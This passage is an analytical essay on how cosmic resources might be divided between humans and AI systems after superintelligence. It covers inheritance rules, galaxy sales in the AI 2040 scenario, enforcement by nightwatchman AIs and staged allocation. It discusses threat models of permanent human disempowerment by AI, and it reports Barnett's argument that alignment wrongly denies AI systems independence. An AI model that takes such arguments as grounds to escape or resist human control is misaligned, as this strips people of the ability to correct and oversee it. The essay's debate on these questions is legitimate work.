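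The difference becomes much larger over several generations. Suppose 1,000 people each have 1,000 units of resources. Ten of them and their descendants have four children per couple, while the other 990 and their descendants have two. Each generation dies and leaves everything to the next, and people marry only within their own group. After ten generations, the large-family group has grown from 10 people to 10,240, and the other group still has 990.

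| | Births dilute everyone's portion | Births divide only the parents' portions |
|---|---|---|
| Each person from the small-family group | 89 units | 1,000 units |
| Each person from the large-family group | 89 units | 0.98 units |

If population growth dilutes everyone's share equally, the 1% of the original population who choose to have large families reduce everyone else's resources by 91%. If each family instead divides its own share among its descendants, people in small families lose nothing, but those born into large families have about a thousandth as much as their neighbours, even though they didn't choose their parents or how many siblings they have.

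A minimum inheritance would be a compromise. If parents had to leave each child at least 100 units, the large-family group could double three times, which would leave its members with 125 units each. Another doubling would break the rule, so from then on they could only have enough children to replace themselves. They would still be much poorer than the small-family group, but no child would start with almost nothing. This is essentially Shulman and Bostrom's bond, set well above what a person needs to survive.

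Everyone's portion could also return to a common pool when they died. Newborns could then get full portions without reducing anyone else's, as long as births did not exceed deaths. But parents could no longer leave their stars to their children, and people who stopped ageing would rarely die, so they would return very little to the pool.

### Claims to galaxies in *AI 2040*

Once people have individual portions, they may want to sell them. In the Epilogue to *AI 2040* and its Space Governance Supplement, people receive claims to resources in space and can trade them for assets on Earth. The supplement suggests that nightwatchman AIs could enforce these property rights, as Forethought mentions. In the Epilogue, some people buy up others' galaxies, and wealth from before superintelligence becomes lasting control of space. Those who end up with less are still very rich by today's standards.

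The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and its space chapters are among its most speculative parts. Alexander writes that the main text omits these chapters because a discussion of which auction should allocate galaxies might put off officials in Washington.

Some people are already making plans for such a market. In *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, Landymore (2026) reports on Leopold Aschenbrenner, the founder of Situational Awareness, and mocks the idea for ignoring the speed of light. If all human wealth today, roughly $500 trillion, bought all 4 billion reachable galaxies, the average price would be $125,000. If humans had only a 0.01% share of those galaxies, each would cost $1.25 billion on average. These figures indicate how much of space today's fortunes could buy if present property rights survived superintelligence,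 but they don't predict a price, and *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the assumption that those rights will survive.

### Inequality in length of life

One critic of the Epilogue objects that people would be unequal in lifespan as well as in luxuries. The value of extra years of life may not level off as the value of extra luxuries does. A thousand galaxies contain about 1,000 times as much usable energy as one, so they could keep a mind running about 1,000 times as long.

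Half a galaxy of Sun-like stars would release enough light to give one person 10 kilowatts for about 2 × 10⁴³ years, if they could store it without loss. An owner with 1,000 times as much energy could last 1,000 times longer. Nobody knows whether any person, machine or store of energy could survive for a tiny fraction of that time. If a fatal accident was likely within a trillion years, the extra energy would help only if the owner used it for better protection.

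The objection is stronger for digital minds, because they could use more energy to think faster. A rich digital mind could fit more years of experience into the same calendar time, even if it could not postpone its death. People with biological bodies could not use wealth this way, so the inequality would depend partly on how many people became digital.

The critic also worries that if people expect today's wealth to fix their position forever, they will have a strong reason, before superintelligence arrives, to take reckless risks, cut corners and oppose safety measures that would delay their profits. The supplement describes a similar danger: people who expect bargaining power to determine the final division will compete for position when they should be cooperating on safety. The Epilogue includes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically, but many would probably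 try to look altruistic to get a share. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario partly to avoid an extreme concentration of power, so it would be unfortunate if free sales produced one.

### Would people sell?

The critic compares the plan with the voucher privatisation that Russia began in 1992. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold them cheaply, and a small group gained control of much of the economy within a decade. Ownership did not stay equal, because the vouchers were easy to sell and their holders were poor.

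Someone with a dividend of $1.6 million would be under much less pressure to sell than a Russian family was in the 1990s. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that most people would sell at all. The commenter estimates that each person would receive about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Some owners would also have unusual reasons to keep their claims, such as wanting new forms of life to worship them.

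Buyers might not lack the money for long. If a tenth of humanity sold their shares for $10 million each, buyers would need $8.2 quadrillion, or about 16 times all the wealth in the world today. But in the scenario, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. If total wealth grew at the same rate, these purchases would take only about 8% of it. Even people who didn't need cash could sell for too little, because a buyer with better AI advice might know much more than they did about what a distant galaxy was worth.

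The same commenter objects to giving large parts of the universe to religious or political fanatics, even if they never sell. The plan bans slavery and torture, but other readers suggested that residents might also need a right to leave. This matters because a galaxy owner could create billions of minds who held no share of their own, and a fair division among today's people would do little for those minds if the owner could rule them. One of the scenario's authors replied that sufficiently wise AI systems could probably work out how to define such abuses, but conceded that making them that wise may be very difficult.

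### Portions that nobody can sell

The critic mainly proposes making portions inalienable, so that owners cannot sell them, pledge them as security for a loan or lease them out for 1,000 years. Similarly, the law in many countries bars people from selling their organs, and Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. The supplement considers a waiting period before people may sell, which would protect them from hasty decisions but not from mistakes they make after it ends.

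A complete ban would also block trades that benefit both sides. Someone who wants a traditional life on Earth may place almost no value on stars billions of light-years away and gladly trade them for nearby land. People with less than a whole galaxy might want to pool their portions. The critic answers that the law forbids people to sell themselves into slavery, even willingly, because some losses are too permanent to leave to a contract. Under a ban, owners could still mine their stars and send the products home.

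Distance limits that answer, because goods from about seven-eighths of the reachable volume could never get to Earth. Under a ban on sales, an owner who stayed on Earth would keep their title to resources in that region but could not use them. Letting people swap distant stars for nearby ones of equal usefulness would help, but somebody would have to judge whether the exchange was fair.

Disguised sales would also be difficult to stop. An owner could promise a buyer all of a star's power forever without transferring the star. If a child's portion comes from the parents, parents must be able to transfer stars to their children, so a seller could adopt the buyer and transfer the star that way. Enforcers would have to look at who actually controlled and benefited from a portion. Even a perfectly enforced ban could be repealed, as Tegmark feared would happen to the ban on selling land in human-only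 zones.

Letting people sell only part of their share might avoid the worst effects of both a ban and a free market. If the law protected 1% and allowed trade in the rest, someone with 4.9 million stars could never fall below 49,000. That would be more than enough to keep one person out of poverty, but it would do almost nothing to prevent the thousandfold differences in lifespan that worry the critic. A narrower problem is that later rounds of allocation could not easily correct sales, which is one argument for releasing resources in stages.

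### Alexander's moon

Alexander thinks people worry far too much about ending up in a permanent underclass. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, which appeared some months before *AI 2040*, he argues that most possible futures end either in everyone's death or in plenty for everyone. Only a narrow range ends with a few oligarchs owning everything, and even then ordinary people would probably be fine. He notes that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the worst case in that scenario is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander advises people to use the last years before superintelligence to do something worth remembering rather than try to get a slightly bigger moon.

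The gift would be tiny by the donor's standards. The Milky Way has about 30 stars for every living person, so one galaxy could probably supply everyone with a moon. A moon the size of ours has more surface area than Africa, and with the same sunlight it could support about 1.3 trillion people at 10 kilowatts each.

This is a good answer to someone who fears being poor but a weaker one to someone who fears being dependent, because a pledge by one rich person gives nobody else a right to a moon. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges elsewhere that it may feel "weird and bad" for a small number of immortal trillionaires to control most of the cosmos forever. A moon is also a territorial share, and if one owner's descendants grew in number by 1% a year, they would need all of its sunlight after about 2,800 years.

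## Whether a fixed share ends human expansion

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that if AI companies stay on their present course, AI systems with slight concern for humans will keep them alive and comfortable on a tiny part of the available resources, and humans will never get more. Humanity would be in a similar position to someone who owned a moon and lived very well but had no influence over the rest of the universe.

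### Comfort without room to grow

According to the essay, humans would probably live comfortably because a technologically mature superintelligence would need nothing from them. Animals on factory farms suffer as a side effect of cheap food production, and conquerors have often mistreated people while exploiting them, but a superintelligence would have no reason to exploit humans. It could run the human part of the world well using only a fraction of the resources set aside for humans. The essay's analogy is a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which few people would probably allow to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

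One commenter is less hopeful, because people have often failed to protect indigenous peoples and endangered species, and AI systems learn from human data. The commenter also points out that people who receive charity don't choose its form. For example, Jeff Bezos generously had Apollo 11 rocket engines raised from the seabed for the Smithsonian, but others might have preferred the money.

Even well-treated humans would lose the chance to grow. A given amount of matter can do only so much computing, so a person who wanted to become as capable as the strongest AI systems would need about as much matter as those systems had. The essay adds that a mind gathered around one star avoids the long signal delays between stars. Light crosses the Earth's orbit in about 17 minutes but takes more than four years to reach the nearest other star. If humans owned one star, they might build one mind of the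 largest practical size, while AI systems could build one at every other star.

A small share would also limit how long human civilisation could last. Stars will burn out, black holes will evaporate and protons may decay, so everyone will eventually have to live on stored resources. If humans could store all the light that a star like the Sun gives off in its life, that energy would supply 8.2 billion people with 10 kilowatts each for about 5 × 10²² years, more than 3 trillion times the age of the universe. The limit would therefore hardly matter to a constant population of people like us, but a growing population or much larger minds would reach it far sooner.

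Humans could not expect to recover what they had given up. The essay argues that technology will probably reach its limits long before anyone settles the whole reachable universe, so neighbouring civilisations will have no technical advantage over one another and each will keep what it claimed. The essay is discussing borders with aliens, but the argument applies equally to humans who live among AI systems and hope to catch up later.

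In the comments, the essay's author guesses a 20% chance of extinction, a 1% chance of a future badly at odds with what people would have wanted, and a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment.

Humans might get more if many AI systems didn't seek to expand. One commenter asks why intelligence should always be greedy, when so many human traditions teach moderation. Another replies that modest AI systems probably wouldn't restrain greedy ones, which would outgrow them. A third observes that heads of trillion-dollar companies are usually less ruthless than drug dealers, so the most selfish strategy doesn't always win. But states and their laws constrain companies, and AI systems would need similar constraints for unclaimed space to stay unclaimed.

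### Waiting a thousand years

The essay argues that humanity is about to give up most of its future to save very little time. If AI systems would leave humans a tiny share of resources within ten years, humans could plausibly get far more by waiting, perhaps 1,000 years, to build superintelligence.

During this delay, the expansion of the universe would put only a small share of the reachable galaxies out of reach. The essay's estimate is one galaxy every few years. Ord's rate implies about one every 15 months if 4 billion are within reach, so a 1,000-year wait would lose about 800. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes even a delay of several million years as "brief", because reaching just 1% of the attainable resources would take billions of years.

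Humanity might destroy itself during the wait, but the essay argues that almost all the dangers on this timescale come from human activity, and that a world able to ban superintelligence for 1,000 years could probably control those dangers too. This is plausible but not certain, because inspectors might find large data centres more easily than small laboratories that breed viruses.

Whether waiting is worth the risk depends on how much a small share satisfies people. If humanity has a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying itself each year, it has about a 90% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. This comparison uses the author's guesses as the odds without waiting.

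- Someone with linear value cares almost entirely about the 2% chance of a large share. Waiting is better for them if it raises that chance to more than about 2.2%.
- Someone who would be content with a tiny share already has a 79% chance of a good outcome. Waiting is better for them only if it raises that chance above 87%.

If the yearly risk were one in 1,000, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the wait. Waiting would be worthwhile for the person with linear value only if it raised the chance of a large share to at least 5.4%. The person content with a tiny share should not wait, even if success after the wait were guaranteed.

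People alive today would lose the most from waiting, since they would die before superintelligence could extend their lives. The essay suggests cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. It argues that the unpopularity of cryonics shows that few people take the life-extension argument seriously, but many people may doubt that cryonics works. One commenter notes that nobody can yet revive a frozen mouse, and suspects that a reconstructed person would be more like a twin of the original than the same person.

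AI systems might impose the wait themselves. The essay suggests that the first AI systems able to do research without humans could see superintelligence as a threat to their goals and pause its development until they knew how to align it. A commenter expects the opposite, because an AI may not care about preserving its current values and may welcome a smarter successor.

### Is a small share an existential catastrophe?

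Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as either extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development, so one can happen without anyone dying. One form is "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches the limits of technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". The outcome is dismal if humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved, and irremediable if nobody can feasibly put it right later.

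A small share that can never grow is irremediable. Whether it is also dismal depends on how much value it provides. Bostrom's simplest model assumes that value is proportional to the number of similar lives. He estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ years of life in total, or one part in 10¹⁶ of that minimum.

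The table shows what fraction of the greatest possible value humans would get from a small share, assuming 4 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. The second row assumes that each doubling of energy use adds the same value. Present energy use would have to double about 44 times to match one star's whole output, and about 112 times to match the output of all the stars.

| How someone values resources | Value of one star | Value of a 0.01% share |
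|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.01% |
| Equal gain from every doubling | 39% | 88% |
| Saturating, with half of all value at about 0.001% of the reachable universe | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 90% |
| Saturating, with half of all value at one ten-thousandth of a star | 99.99% | almost 100% |

If value is linear, both the 0.01% share and the single star would be existential catastrophes. In the last row, neither would be. The third row uses the curve that fits Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, where a 0.01% share is excellent but a single star is almost worthless. So anyone who defends a one-star share has to show that value not only saturates but does so very early.

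A fixed share is probably enough for ordinary comforts. It is hard to think of a private pleasure that needs more than an equal portion of one ten-thousandth of the Sun's output. Someone who wanted many different civilisations to flourish might still find one star very limiting. Bostrom doesn't define how small a part must be to count as dismal, so it is unclear whether the 39% in the second row qualifies.

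An earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, describes the worst class of harms as those that kill people or permanently reduce their potential to live as they "aspire to". By that description, someone who hopes for a good life on Earth could lose nothing under a one-star share, but someone who hopes to settle other galaxies would lose nearly everything.

Whether confinement to one star would be a catastrophe also depends on how we define catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. If humans might have had the whole universe, confinement to one star destroys almost all of their potential. The effect on expected value depends on how much someone values resources beyond one star. On the guesses above, someone fully satisfied by one star starts with an expected value of about 79%, so learning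 that humanity will certainly get one star would be very good news. Someone who values resources linearly starts with at most about 2%, and the same news would reduce that almost to zero.

Bostrom also uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include AI systems. If they filled the other galaxies with happy, conscious lives, humanity in this sense might fulfill much of its potential even though humans had only one star. If the AI systems were not conscious, the universe could be rich but effectively uninhabited. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defines humanity's future more narrowly, excluding alien-minded AI systems unless people and their descendants would, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of it.

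### Accepting a smaller role

Millidge expects human owners of capital to lose their dominance but doubts that most people would mind very much. Almost no one has any control over the economy, technology or government today. One vote rarely changes an election, and parents have only moderate influence over what their children believe. Most people still find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies, and Millidge thinks hardly anyone wants to control the universe. So most people may not care much whether the bankers, scientists and officials who shape their lives are humans or AI systems.

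A small share could also be ample. Millidge suggests that a billionth of the stars would amount to hundreds of galaxies. If 4 billion galaxies are within reach, that share would be only four galaxies, but it would still provide nearly 50 stars for every living person.

The comparison with present life leaves out some protections that people have now. Human rulers need clean air and food as much as the people they rule, and people who are powerless individually can strike, vote or rebel together. Their grandchildren may also gain the power they lack. Humans under superintelligent AI could lose all of these protections at once. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes humans as unlikely to survive for long after AI systems take control of the future and most of its resources.

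Millidge accepts that fierce competition between AI systems could displace humans, and that a single misaligned AI might leave them nothing. But AI systems can copy themselves almost without error, so natural selection would have little variation to act on. They might also agree to avoid a ruinous race, since it would hurt them too. Rich societies now spend about 0.1% of their income on foreign aid and 30% on welfare. Millidge warns against projecting these figures onto an AI civilisation, though even 0.1% is a million times larger than a one-billionth share.

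Matthew Barnett goes further and argues that a loss of human dominance could be good. In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that few people now regret the decline of the aristocracy. His argument covers only a peaceful decline, in which humans have a smaller share of the world's wealth and power but keep their rights and aren't robbed. It does not cover a case where AI systems make the planet too hot for people.

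Barnett's moral argument compares AI systems with children. Parents let their children grow up and become independent and perhaps powerful. If an AI has a similarly rich mind, Barnett sees no good reason to deny it the same freedom just because it runs on a computer. Barnett argues that a plan to engineer a child who existed only to serve its parents would horrify people, yet much work on AI alignment aims at something similar.

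If Barnett is right, the 99.99% of resources that AI systems held under a 0.01% deal would be part of a good future rather than a loss. This argument holds only if the AI systems' lives or preferences matter morally. Barnett expects advanced AI systems to have complex preferences and probably experiences, partly because consciousness seems common among animals and so may be useful to any mind that acts in the world. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI systems. Barnett's view would also offer little reassurance to people who care specifically about the survival of human culture.

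Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a shared project that includes science, art, a fairer society and the lives of people's grandchildren. With the resources of one star, people could continue to have families and make art for an extremely long time. They might have little left to discover in science, since AI systems would probably have discovered most things already.

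Even people who would be happy with one star have a reason to keep larger options open. Bostrom argues that our present ideas about value may be badly confused, and that a wiser future humanity should still be able to act on better ones. Several designs for a human share would allow later expansion.

### A fraction that grows with AI territory

Humans could receive 0.01% of whatever AI systems settled. Forethought suggests that its nightwatchmen might collect taxes to pay for public goods. They could collect the human share in the same way, but as star systems. For every 10,000 new star systems that settlers reached, a nightwatchman would choose one by lottery and keep AI systems out of it. Because the nightwatchman would arrive with the settlers, they would have no chance to strip the system before it was reserved.

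This design loses no galaxies through delay, because AI settlers can leave as soon as they are ready. Some light from the reserved stars would be wasted until humans arrived or had collectors built there. A star like the Sun burns about one ten-billionth of its usable fuel each year, so leaving its light uncollected for 1,000 years would waste about one ten-millionth of that fuel.

Human territory would keep growing as long as AI territory did, at a rate limited by the speed of light. But humans would never have more than 0.01% of the total. Someone who values resources linearly would still regard this as permanent disempowerment.

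### Release in stages

The Space Governance Supplement to *AI 2040* considers distributing 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Later generations could correct early mistakes, and humans who began with little could receive more. If nobody set out for the undistributed resources in the meantime, a century's delay would put about 80 of the 4 billion reachable galaxies out of reach, and a million years' delay only about 800,000.

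If later rounds were much further apart, AI caretakers could set out at once and hold the galaxies until people on Earth decided who should own them. Light leaving now can reach about 3 billion light years farther than probes leaving now at 99% of light speed. Even if that difference shrank by one light year every year, which is faster than it really will, messages sent within about 3 billion years could still reach all the caretakers' galaxies. But people would have to trust the caretakers before sending them out.

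The first round may be the most dangerous, because a tenth of the reachable universe is 400 million galaxies, and whoever received them could become strong enough to take the rest. Nightwatchmen would have to be in place before that round.

Resources in the Solar System pose the same problem sooner. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that one country or company could use them to turn a temporary technical lead into permanent dominance. It suggests that new space laws require international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System or any claim to resources there. Other limits could take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's economy.

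Governments are not moving towards a reserve. Salter (2026) reports in *How do we settle the final frontier?* that on November 3 the White House declared the Solar System open to "development, use, and the establishment of a permanent presence" by Americans. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but Forethought notes that it is unclear which private uses of space would violate the treaty.

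### Later shells of space

The critic of *AI 2040* who wanted to ban the sale of human portions also proposes dividing space by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now. A future competition or civic process would allocate the next shell, from 1,000 to 2,000 light years, and so on outwards.

This would release far fewer stars at the start than a first round of 10%, which would hand out 4 × 10¹⁹. At the density of stars near the Sun, a ball with a radius of 1,000 light years contains about 17 million stars, or one for every 480 living people. Early owners of the innermost region would therefore be much weaker relative to the reserve.

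They would also be closest to the next shell and could send probes into it early. Nightwatchmen would have to stop every unauthorised launch from the settled region, since a single self-copying probe could claim an enormous territory.

Allocating shells one by one need not slow settlers down. If settlers leave Earth at 99% of light speed and a message follows them at light speed, the message can leave later and still arrive at the same time. The time available for a decision is about 1% of the distance in light years:

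- for a shell 1,000 light years away, about 10 years;
- for a shell 100,000 light years away, about 1,000 years.

If people on Earth took longer, the settlers would have to wait at the boundary or follow rules they had brought with them. Asking Earth for instructions from 100,000 light years away would be impractical, because they would wait 200,000 years for a reply.

Shells keep space open without reserving it for humans. If digital minds held most of the votes when a shell came up for allocation, humans might get nothing from it. A guarantee would need to give humans a minimum fraction of each shell. The critic also expects later rounds to need adjustments for people who used earlier gains to enhance themselves, because they might otherwise win every contest.

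### A right to buy more

Humans who wanted more territory could buy it from AI systems. This needs no timetable, but nothing stops the AI systems from using the territory before humans can afford it. In 1,000 years, the stars a human wanted to buy could already have been turned into fuel stores or computers. A right to buy territory is useful only if the law also reserves some for humans to buy.

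Humans would probably fall further behind while they saved. If their wealth started at 0.01% of the total and grew one percentage point a year more slowly than AI wealth, it would fall to 0.0001% after about 460 years. To reach 1% in the same time, it would have to grow one percentage point a year faster than the wealth of superintelligent investors. AI systems could also refuse to sell. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes an argument that an owner who starts with more than half of all resources can keep increasing its share without trading with anyone.

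Humans who wanted more territory would do best to buy it from impatient AI systems. An AI that discounted the future by 3% a year would value one star now as much as about 7 trillion stars in 1,000 years. Patient humans could lend it the output of a few stars in return for a very large territory later. But the AI would have a strong incentive to break its promise when the loan came due, so an enforcer would have to hold the promised territory from the day of the loan. Fixing the price in advance would also help, since AI buyers could otherwise bid up the price of every star that humans wanted.

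### Expiry dates

The rule that limits humans to a small share could expire. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions end after a set period unless people renew them. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the Earth belongs to the living generation. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join.

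AI systems complicate the choice of period. Minds that never die have no next generation, and a mind that thought 1,000 times as fast as a human would experience 19,000 years between Jefferson's 19-year renewals. Forethought suggests that a law might instead expire after a certain amount of computing has been done. If the limit were 20 years' worth of computing at the present rate, and computing power doubled every year, the law would expire after about four years.

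The terms that apply when an agreement expires matter more than its length. If the whole division of resources lapsed, humans would have to bargain again with AI systems that had probably become much stronger, and could lose the share they had. A safer agreement would make the human minimum permanent and let only the AI systems' rights to everything else expire. The AI systems would lease most of the universe, and people could decide at each renewal whether to keep some of it for humans.

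Settlement could start at once under such a lease, so no galaxies would be lost to delay. But AI systems that expect to lose a star in 19 years have a reason to strip it first. The lease would need to limit how much fuel and matter they could use or carry away before each renewal, and nightwatchmen would have to enforce the limit. The nightwatchmen would also need instructions in case a renewal date arrived before Earth's decision did.
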